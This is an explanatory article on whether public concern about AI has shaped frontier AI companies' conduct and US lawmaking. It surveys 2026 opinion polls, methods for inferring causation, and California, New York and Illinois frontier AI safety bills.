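# Does public concern change what frontier AI companies do and what laws are passed?

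## Public concern about AI and how it could reach a company or a law

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a mass consumer product after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following summer, about half of American adults told pollsters they were more worried than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, and the share has stayed near half since. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers decide what to build, how to test it, when to release it and whom to sell it to, within the limits the law sets.

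Critics have asked frontier AI companies for changes and governments for laws, and they have got some of both. A concession is a change that a company or government makes in the direction its critics demanded, whether or not it lasts. Some concessions may be responses to public worry, but they can also have other causes. A company can tighten a safety policy because its engineers or insurers want it to, and a legislature can pass a bill that a few specialists drafted and hardly any voters have heard of. Crediting a concession to public worry therefore requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

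### Concern, salience and activism

Public concern is the share of people who say in surveys that AI worries them or that they want it restrained. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they decide how to vote. Activism is organised action to press a demand, such as protests, petitions, boycotts, open letters, staff revolts and campaigns for a ballot measure. A large majority can worry about AI but not consider it when they vote, and a few dozen organisers can win a demand that most people never hear of. News coverage tends to group concern, salience and activism together under words like "backlash". Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of survey research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that what people think about a thing differs from how they feel about it, and that neither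 translates directly into what they do.

Imagine two voters, Maria and Tom, whose senator must vote on a bill to require outside safety tests of AI models. Maria supports the bill and would tell any pollster so, but she chooses between candidates on the price of groceries and does not know how her senator has voted on AI. Tom thinks he will lose his job if the bill passes, and he will vote against anyone who backs it. Suppose that 70% of their state's voters are like Maria, 10% are like Tom and the rest do not care about the bill. Suppose also that if the bill were not an issue, each group would split evenly between the senator and a challenger who opposes it.

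If the senator backs the bill, then out of every 1,000 voters she gains nothing from the 700 like Maria and loses the 50 like Tom who would have voted for her. A race tied at 500 to 500 becomes a 550 to 450 defeat. To cancel that loss, 100 of the 700 voters like Maria would have to start voting on the bill. The arithmetic is the same if the single-issue voters want the bill and she opposes it. Activism matters here because it changes the senator's estimate of how many voters care, and because voters like Maria won't know how she voted unless someone tells them.

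### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, about the pace of AI development in the United States. 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

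Two weeks later, on October 9–13, the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI is good or bad for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% answered bad and 42% good. Strong views were mostly negative, with 17% choosing "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI is good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

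The usual source for trends in public support for AI regulation is Navigator Research, a polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in early October 2026 and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was up six points from December 2025, when the question, as reported in Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, offered more regulation "to limit its potential negative impact on society". Chance alone can produce a gap of roughly four points between two samples of about 1,000 people each, so the rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than six points. Most of it came from Democrats, whose support rose from 63% to 74%, while support among Republicans rose from 59% to 61%.

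None of these series goes back far. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) presents the latest round, a survey of 3,488 adults conducted June 22–28, 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
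|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between two surveys, which *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) dates to December 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading. Since then the national figure has barely changed, although the figure for adults under 30 has risen from 42% to 55%. The share of people who say government does too little also appears flat over 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 65% in February and March, and ABC News reported two-thirds in October, though its question covered only the federal government.

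The share of people who consider AI a political priority has risen. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI. That rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, about level with crime and taxes but well below inflation and the cost of living, at 61%. In another September poll, however, AI came last of 13 issues. If the level of concern drove politicians, their push on AI should have come in 2023. Any legislature that acted on AI in 2025 did so when very few voters, on Navigator's measure, ranked it among their priorities.

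Opinion is more favourable in much of the rest of the world. In 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places China and Southeast Asia among the most optimistic.

### How a poll's design moves the number

Offering a middle answer has a large effect on how many people a survey counts as positive about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys with random samples. Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% were mainly excited. Ipsos reported only good and bad, and 42% said good. The two questions differ in other ways too, but the 9% is not the share of Americans who see any good in AI. In all five surveys,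 more people were negative than positive.

Answers to questions about catastrophe are at least as sensitive to wording. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said very and 35% said somewhat, and Quinnipiac put the combined 73% in the headline of *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later Ipsos asked how high the risk of human extinction from AI was, and 33% said high. The two results are compatible because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely, as most people are about house fires.

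When a poll makes respondents choose between two policies, the result depends heavily on what the second policy is. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters several such questions on June 10–11, 2026. In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation. The standards option mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the no-regulation option put all the responsibility on users. Few people would defend the no-regulation option as worded, so the 78% probably overstates how many would back a real bill once opponents had described its drawbacks.

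The same poll contains a clearer example. The institute asked about a ban on a local data center, a large building full of computers that train and run AI models. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards. A campaigner for bans could accurately quote the first number and a developer the second. The institute published both, along with its finding that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings.

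Sponsors mostly influence a poll by choosing which questions to ask and which result to put at the top, and seldom by reporting false numbers. A result that is awkward for the sponsor therefore deserves some extra weight. One example is the poll that ranked AI last of 13 issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that it was done for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician who had made his name opposing the AI industry.

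Sampling is a separate problem. Many AI polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join online, and Roser excluded these polls because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%. The age pattern of AI concern also differs between polls. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. In Pew's survey, the youngest and oldest groups were only four points apart, and in the ABC poll, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society.

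How concerned the public appears can also depend on which finding a survey's headline reports. In one week of September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) led with pessimism about work, while *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) led with optimism outweighing concern. The two findings are compatible, because a person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still feel positive about it.

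### Who decides what

Whether concern has any effect depends partly on where it lands, since no single body governs AI.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| The company | Which models to train and release, which customers to accept, what safety policy to adopt beyond the law |
| City or county | Land use and building permits, including those for data centers; how local schools and police use AI |
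| State | Safety, consumer and child-protection law, and who pays for harm, unless federal law overrides it |
| Congress | National law, including preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject) |
| President | Executive orders, federal purchasing, export controls and the priorities of federal agencies; an order alone cannot repeal a state law |
| European Union | Binding rules for AI on the European market, including models from American companies |

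### Routes from concern to a decision

Voting is the most obvious way for public concern to affect laws. As the Maria and Tom arithmetic shows, voters must care enough about AI to switch candidates, and they must see a difference between the candidates. The second condition is only weakly met at present. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. A voter who worries about AI may not know which party to choose, though either party could still become the more trusted one on the issue. In about half the states, citizens can bypass the parties and put a law on the ballot themselves.

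Lawmakers can also respond to public concern before anybody votes. Legislatures don't have time to consider every bill, and a member who expects an issue to grow has a reason to work on it early. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that as AI enters mass politics, public preferences increasingly shape which options elected officials can credibly pursue. If so, concern may affect when a bill advances more than what is in it, because a legislator who hears that the public wants "more regulation" still doesn't know which regulation people want. When Navigator let people name up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

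Customers can put pressure on an AI company by leaving, but the people most worried about AI tend to use it least. Navigator found that 58% of people who rarely or never use AI were more anxious than hopeful about it, while 11% were more hopeful. Among frequent users, 40% were more hopeful and 26% more anxious. A boycott would have to recruit from these frequent users. Some might join, since 62% of them also want more regulation, but people who want a rule for everyone may still be unwilling to give up a tool they use every day. Businesses that buy AI in bulk can have more influence, because one large client worried about its own reputation can matter more to an AI company than thousands of subscribers.

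Staff have leverage because their skills are scarce and rivals are hiring. A few dozen senior researchers threatening to resign can hurt a frontier developer more than a large street protest can. But their worries may differ from the public's. Stanford HAI cites a Pew comparison in which 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. A staff revolt by itself is therefore poor evidence that public concern has reached a company.

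One family or business can sue without majority public support if it can show harm, and the lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents whatever the verdict. Public opinion still has a limited influence through juries and through state attorneys general, most of whom are elected and choose which cases to bring.

A small number of people may have the most influence over local permits for data centers. A data center needs land, electricity and often water, and a county board or city council with a handful of members commonly decides whether it can be built on a given site. Two hundred angry residents at a hearing can be a noticeable share of the votes in the next local election, and polls show wide opposition to data centers. Some places have adopted a moratorium, a temporary ban on new building. But a developer refused in one county can try the next, so the result may be a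 delay or higher costs, with no change in the AI models themselves.

### Forces on the other side

A company can pay lobbyists to follow a bill through every committee, offer replacement wording and argue that a clause is unworkable, which is sometimes true. Members of the public who support the bill rarely know that the committee is meeting. The company's advantage is larger when an issue gets less public attention, because voters won't punish a legislator for weakening a bill they aren't following.

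Campaign money can hurt legislators who support AI regulation, even where most voters agree with them. It is spent mainly through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give the money to candidates. When Bores ran for a New York seat in Congress, the AI industry made him one of its main targets, as Gold reports, and he lost. Whether or not the money decided the result, a case like this can make other politicians wary of supporting regulation.

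Competition between companies limits what any one of them will concede. A frontier developer that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers and researchers to a rival that does not. Its managers might prefer stricter rules for everybody and still refuse to go first. Critics therefore have a reason to press for laws, which bind the rivals too. A company can also point to competition as a respectable argument for turning down a demand aimed at it alone.

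Governments make the same argument about other countries. ABC News reports that President Donald Trump has defended data centers as helping to defeat China in a global AI race. But voters do not seem to put innovation first when they have to choose between it and safety. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could measure how much each feature changed the chance that people picked a proposal. People were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. The United States was among the countries where this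 preference was strongest. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

That gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that majority opinion sets federal policy by itself. It does not show whether lobbying and fear of China have outweighed the public's preference or whether most people have never pushed for it, since survey respondents can choose between two proposals without doing anything to support their choice.

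## How to tell whether public concern caused a change

American state legislators introduced 191 bills about AI in 2023, a 440% increase on the year before, according to Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Fourteen became law. Public concern about AI jumped in the same year, but the timing alone doesn't show that concern led to the bills. Legislators could try ChatGPT for themselves, and they read the same news as everyone else, so they might have introduced most of the bills even if public concern had not risen.

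Nobody can directly observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the public concern. Researchers can look for a stand-in, such as a similar place where people worried less, or for evidence within the case of why the decision-makers acted.

### Why the order of events proves little

A confounder is a third factor that drives both public concern and the outcome, so the two can move together without one causing the other. In AI cases it is often a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws public and political attention to an issue. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. The incident alarms parents across the state, and it also alarms a state senator, who drafts a bill that week. Public concern rose before the bill passed, but it didn't cause the bill, because the senator was reacting to the incident itself. If she had instead ignored the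 incident until many parents wrote to her, public concern would have been part of how the incident led to the bill.

Hatz and colleagues' survey shows how hard it is to tell whether officials are responding to public concern or simply share it. They questioned 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Voters' worry grew in the same period, so the officials may have been following their voters, or they may have been reacting as members of the public themselves. 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, which fits the second explanation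 better, since voters have little reason to lobby an official who has nothing to decide. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences during that year.

Causation can also run the other way, because the outcome, or the people who control it, can shape public concern. In May 2023, while concern was rising, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings raised concern, and the same executives then endorsed a law, it would be wrong to treat the law as a victory of the public over the companies. Politicians can have a similar effect. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to adopt their own party leaders' positions on polarised issues, so a governor who campaigns for an AI bill may create some of the support she later cites.

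Observers can underestimate the influence of public concern when companies anticipate it. A company that expects a backlash can drop a feature before anyone complains, so outsiders see a change made under no apparent pressure. Enough cases like this would make public pressure look ineffective, even though fear of a backlash caused each change. Observers can also overestimate that influence, because a company that had already decided to make a change can gain some goodwill by crediting its critics.

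The last problem is studying only successes. If activists campaign against 100 companies and 20 give way, a book about those 20 will describe an energetic campaign in every case. But if 15 of 100 similar companies that faced no campaign made the same change anyway, because it was cheap or their lawyers advised it, then the campaigns explain only about 5 of the 20 successes. Readers can't work this out from the book because it omits the campaigns that failed and the companies that nobody targeted.

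### Rain on the day of a protest

Ideally, researchers would test the effect of activism by assigning protests to places at random. They can't do that, but rain affects turnout almost at random. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on April 15, 2009, the federal tax filing deadline. Places with large rallies probably had more angry conservatives to begin with, so simply comparing them with places that had small rallies would be misleading. But whether it rained that day had nothing to do with local politics, and people are less likely to attend a rally in the rain.

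Madestam and colleagues divided 2,758 counties into 588 that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day and 2,170 that did not. They compared counties with a similar historical chance of rain in April, and checked that the wet and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008. On average, 0.16% of a county's population attended a rally. Rain lowered that share by 0.082 percentage points, about half. In the November 2010 congressional elections, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties.

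Dividing the effect on votes by the effect on attendance (1.04 ÷ 0.082) gives a little under 13 additional Republican votes per additional protester. The published estimate is 12.6. The protests also changed how sitting members of Congress voted. In 2010, those whose districts had stayed dry cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, an advocacy group, used to score them. As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and no date produced a combined effect as large.

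The rallies also changed what people thought. In October 2010, strong support for the Tea Party was about six points higher in districts that had stayed dry for the April 2009 rallies, against an average of 12%. Rain cannot have changed what people already believed, so the larger rallies must have persuaded or mobilised people who would otherwise have stayed uninvolved. Activism about AI can likewise cause public concern as well as result from it, so a poll taken after a wave of protests partly measures their effect.

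The estimate of a dozen votes per protester depends on rain having affected the election only by changing the number of protesters. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain might also have spoiled the mood of those who did turn up or kept reporters at home. In that case the estimate is too high, but there is still a difference between wet and dry counties. A larger limitation for studying AI protests is that the method needs hundreds of rallies on one day, and a march outside one AI company's headquarters is only a single case. The Tea Party also fit naturally within the Republican Party, while people worried about AI do not yet clearly trust either party with the issue.

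### How often majorities get their way

If public opinion governs policy, policy should usually match what most people want. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) tested this on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. National polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips used a statistical model to estimate support in each state. States were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, even with other influences accounted for, but policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

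These two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a state adopts a proposal only if at least 70% of its people support it, and five proposals have support of 40%, 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. The state adopts the last two. Policy responds to opinion, because more popular proposals do better. But policy matches majority opinion in only three of the five cases, because the proposals with 55% and 65% support fail despite having a majority. The two-thirds of Americans who want more AI regulation are a clear majority, but they could still fall short of a threshold like this one.

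Other measurements give somewhat higher figures. Matsusaka (2010) found that policy on ten prominent issues across the 50 states matched majority opinion 59% of the time, nine points better than chance. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators' votes matched it 66% of the time. It makes sense that votes match opinion more often than laws do, because a legislator can vote with the public majority and still lose, for instance if the other chamber never takes up the bill.

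The size of the majority and the attention an issue gets both seem to matter. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up to Lax and Phillips, covers seven prominent health and immigration policies in the states. It accounts for each state's earlier policy, so it comes closer to showing why a state changed its policy. States were more likely to move towards majority opinion when the majority was lopsided.

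These studies don't establish cause by themselves. A state may have strict gun laws because its voters want them, or because the same history and party organisations produced both the voters' views and the laws. The studies do provide a baseline for how often laws match the polls, which is somewhere between 50% and 66% of the time. At that rate, neither a match nor a mismatch is surprising, and neither is much evidence of whether the polls had any influence.

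### Average citizens, the affluent and organised groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to measure how much influence the public has after accounting for other powerful groups. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the median income and at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $146,000 a year per household in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups for and against the change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

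The table gives the estimated effect of each group's preferences on adoption, first with that group considered alone and then with all three in one model.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens appear to have a good deal of influence on policy when their preferences are considered alone. Almost none of that influence remains when the preferences of the affluent and the positions of interest groups are held constant. A proposed policy had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens favoured it, but the chance rose from 18% to 45% when support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary citizens "have little or no independent influence on policy at all".

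Bashir (2015) replied that the method could not support so strong a conclusion. Average and affluent Americans agree on most things; the correlation between their preferences was 0.78 even after Gilens and Page had corrected for survey error. When two groups nearly always want the same policies, it is hard to tell which group policymakers are following. Bashir simulated data with the same correlations and gave average citizens a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. The regression still estimated the effect of average citizens at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials.

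He also looked at the 185 proposals on which the two income groups took opposite sides. Median-income Americans got their way on 47% of them. This conflicts with the popular summary of the study, that the rich almost always win. It does not prove that the two groups had equal influence, because median-income Americans were more likely to prefer the existing policy, and most proposals fail regardless of who opposes them.

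Peter Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that average citizens can get much of what they want without having any influence. Suppose 80% of the affluent support policy A and 50% support policy B, while 65% of middle-income people support A and 35% support B. A government that listened only to the affluent would still adopt A before B, as middle-income people would wish. Enns's argument makes the results of Gilens and Page less alarming for democracy, but it also makes it harder to tell whether public concern caused a law to pass, because a law that the public wanted may have passed because someone else wanted it too.

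For AI, the most relevant contest is between the public and organised companies, and the data are more informative about it. The positions of interest groups were almost unrelated to the views of average citizens, with a correlation of 0.04, so their effects are easier to separate. The estimated effect of the groups barely changed when Gilens and Page added the other preferences to the model. Some doubt remains because groups may choose the fights they expect to win. Gilens and Page raise this problem with an earlier study of 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a stand. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what decides whether a proposal becomes law.

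### The public as a thermostat

A successful demand can make its own evidence disappear. Christopher Wlezien set out the reason in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), a study of American opinion on government spending. Most polls ask whether people want more or less of something, so the answers depend on what people already have. In symbols,

R = D − P

where D is the level of policy the public wants, P is the level in force and R is the relative preference, or how much more the public asks for.

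Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 100, people want AI rules at 60 and current rules (P) are at 20. The gap, R, is 40, and a large majority will tell pollsters they want more regulation. If a new law raises P to 45, R falls to 15, and fewer people will ask for more regulation even though nobody has become less worried. Wlezien found this pattern in defence and social spending, where support for further increases tended to fall after spending rose.

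A government that responds to the public will adjust policy according to last year's gap:

change in P = a + b × R (from the year before)

If b is above zero, policy moves in the direction the public asked for. The constant a stands for everything else that pushes policy up or down. Estimating b requires many years of comparable polls and a policy that can be expressed as a number, such as a defence budget. Researchers can't estimate b for AI because the main polling series on AI regulation is about a year old, and there is no agreed way to add up a safety law in one state and a chatbot law in another.

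The thermostat model is still useful for interpreting polls. The rise in support for more AI regulation during 2026 could mean that people had come to want stricter rules, or that they wanted the same rules as before but AI companies' products had outgrown the existing ones. The model also requires people to notice when policy changes. If most people never hear that their state has passed an AI law, their answers will not change when it does, and the steady poll results will not show whether the law met their demand.

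### Business power when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that companies' influence depends on how closely the public follows an issue. He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set the rules for hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters care about takeover rules, and managers usually got the rules they wanted because they had the expertise and legislators had no electoral reason to overrule them. Executive pay drew far more attention, and managers found it harder to keep politicians out of that issue.

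On Culpepper's account, public attention to an issue can weaken a company even if the issue doesn't decide anyone's vote. It may be enough that reporters call and that a legislator who accepts the industry's wording has to explain why. AI is a good test of this account. If Culpepper is right, companies should have had an easier time with bills in 2025 than in the autumn of 2026, when the level of concern was much the same but three times as many Americans named AI as a political priority.

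Public attention does not arrive at random, which makes its effect hard to isolate. A scandal that puts an issue on the front page also gives legislators new information, and it may persuade companies that some regulation is now in their interest. More attention can also bring in groups that disagree with one another, so that no bill passes. In the cases Culpepper chose to compare, business had less power when public attention was higher, and his explanation for this is believable. However, his comparison cannot measure how much attention is enough to cause a change.

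### What researchers have found about AI

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one of the few field experiments on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators and randomly varied the message. Some emails told a story about a person affected by AI, some offered expert information, and others gave only a neutral message. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, and both did better than the neutral message.

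The experiment assigned the emails at random, so no confounder can explain the difference. But it measured clicks, not votes, and every email came from a think tank. It suggests that a grieving parent's testimony may get a legislator's attention as effectively as a technical report. It doesn't show whether knowing that 70% of voters are worried has any such effect. Sending district polling on AI to a random half of a legislature, and then comparing the two halves' votes, would come closer to answering that question.

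*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of real disputes. It is a qualitative study of 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. It sorts the outcomes into four types, and one dispute could produce several.

| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Those affected received money or a corrected decision | British students received corrected exam grades |
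| System | An organisation repaired or withdrew the AI system | Stanford University withdrew an algorithm for distributing COVID-19 vaccines |
| Structural | A law, policy or service changed beyond the single system | Germany's constitutional court struck down the legal basis for a police data system |
| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing of substance changed | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, largely avoided paying European fines |

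Pi and colleagues identified five factors that shaped these results. Concerns had more effect when the harm was concrete and traceable to a particular organisation, and when those affected formed a visible coalition. The results also depended on how much the organisation would lose by giving way and whether an alternative was available. A court or regulator had to be able to enforce a decision. Finally, how people framed a complaint affected what they could win. When Idaho cut disability benefits and refused to reveal the formula it used, calling it a trade secret, the plaintiffs argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017, but the state still had not fully carried it out by 2026.

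Four disputes, over the British exam grades, the Stanford vaccines and two chatbots, ended within the year they began. In each, the harm was immediate and the organisation had an easy alternative. By contrast, opponents of facial recognition in the São Paulo metro had a coalition and public attention, but the authorities had already invested in the system and defended it as a matter of public safety. Pi and colleagues judge that these considerations can be more decisive than a campaign's visibility. If so, the quickest victories are also the hardest to credit to public pressure, because an organisation that can give way easily might have done so after a few complaints.

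The way Pi and colleagues chose their cases limits what anyone can infer from them. They searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", then added cases from earlier research and the news, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept only disputes with an identifiable target and a concrete demand, and stopped collecting at 43, when new cases no longer added new categories. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of dispute exist, but it cannot show how common each kind is, so the share of the 43 that succeeded does not tell us how often such disputes succeed in general. Pi and colleagues say that the sample favours disputes that attracted publicity. It also has no comparison group of AI systems that organisations dropped without any dispute.

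The researchers often already knew the results of the cases they used to work out the five factors, which makes it easy to find a factor that fits. They also studied activism, lawsuits and regulators' actions without measuring how worried the wider public was, and a regulator can fine a company on behalf of people who have never heard of that company.

### Weighing the evidence in a single case

Most of the decisions that matter for frontier AI happened once, at one company or in one legislature, so researchers can't average across many similar cases. They instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence we would expect under each rival explanation. A piece of evidence is useful if it would probably exist if public concern caused the decision, and probably would not exist otherwise.

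Suppose a frontier developer postpones a product after weeks of criticism. From what you know of similar cases, you think there is a 40% chance that public concern caused the delay. You then find an internal memo, written before the decision, that discusses angry customers. You think you would find such a memo 60% of the time if concern had caused the delay and 20% of the time if it had not.

Picture 100 cases like this one. Concern mattered in 40 of them, and 60% of those, or 24, contain a memo. It did not matter in the other 60, and 20% of those, or 12, contain one anyway. That makes 36 cases with a memo, and concern mattered in 24 of them:

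(0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 67%

Finding the memo raises your estimate from 40% to about 67%, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the company would have postponed the product anyway. If a thorough search finds no memo, your estimate should fall, in this example to 25%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between 60% and 20%. A press release in which the company says it "listened to the community" is much weaker evidence, because companies say this whatever their reasons. If you would expect to see such a statement 90% of the time when concern mattered and 80% of the time when it did not, it raises the estimate only from 40% to 43%. Collecting more evidence like this also helps less than it seems to, because ten news stories that all rely on the same press release count as one piece of evidence.

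The percentages are judgements, and people will disagree about them. Someone who started at 10% would end at only 25% after reading the same memo. The calculation can't settle such disagreements, but two people can use it to find out whether they started with different expectations or read the evidence differently.

The British exam dispute provides better evidence than most cases. After the pandemic forced the government to cancel exams in 2020, it used an algorithm to help set students' grades. Prime Minister Boris Johnson publicly called the results "robust" and "dependable". After students protested, the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments. It would have been unlikely to defend the system in those terms if it had already been planning to withdraw it for technical reasons. The reversal is therefore good evidence that pressure of some kind mattered, but it does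 not show how much came from the protesters, from worried members of the government's own party or from the threat of lawsuits.

### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every case, whether it concerns a company's promise or a state's law.

1. What did the public want, and how much did it care? A majority for "more regulation" is not a majority for a particular clause, and wide support may come with little salience. Responses to public consultations are weaker evidence than surveys with random samples, because the people who answer have chosen to take part.
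2. What changed? A promise, a signed law and a change in conduct are different things, and years can separate them, as in Idaho. The comparison should be with what the company or government was already doing or had already planned.
3. What else could explain it? The usual candidates are an alarming incident, a lawsuit, pressure from staff or a large customer, a rival's decision, or simply that the change was cheap. A similar company or state that faced less public concern is the best check, where one exists.
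4. What trace links the concern to the change? Dated documents, amendments that follow a particular demand and sudden reversals are worth more than public statements of thanks. A trace counts only to the extent that it would probably be missing if the public had not cared.

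## State safety laws for frontier AI, from California's veto to Illinois's audits

Between 2024 and 2026 the legislatures of three American states passed four bills meant to reduce the risk that the most capable AI models would cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026. Most polls in those years found majorities for rules of this kind, but majority support was not enough to make SB 1047 law.

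The four bills are not independent tests of the effect of public support, because New York amended its law to resemble California's and Illinois legislators worked from both. In effect, one strict bill failed, and then three states adopted versions of a milder one.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached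 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation.

The California Senate approved an early version of the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. After a summer of lobbying, both chambers passed the final version in late August by about three to one. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for weaker wording, got some of it, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Supporters included the actors' union and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

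Opponents warned that the bill would drive AI companies out of California. But it applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its offices. Researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that the idea that companies would leave was "complete nonsense".

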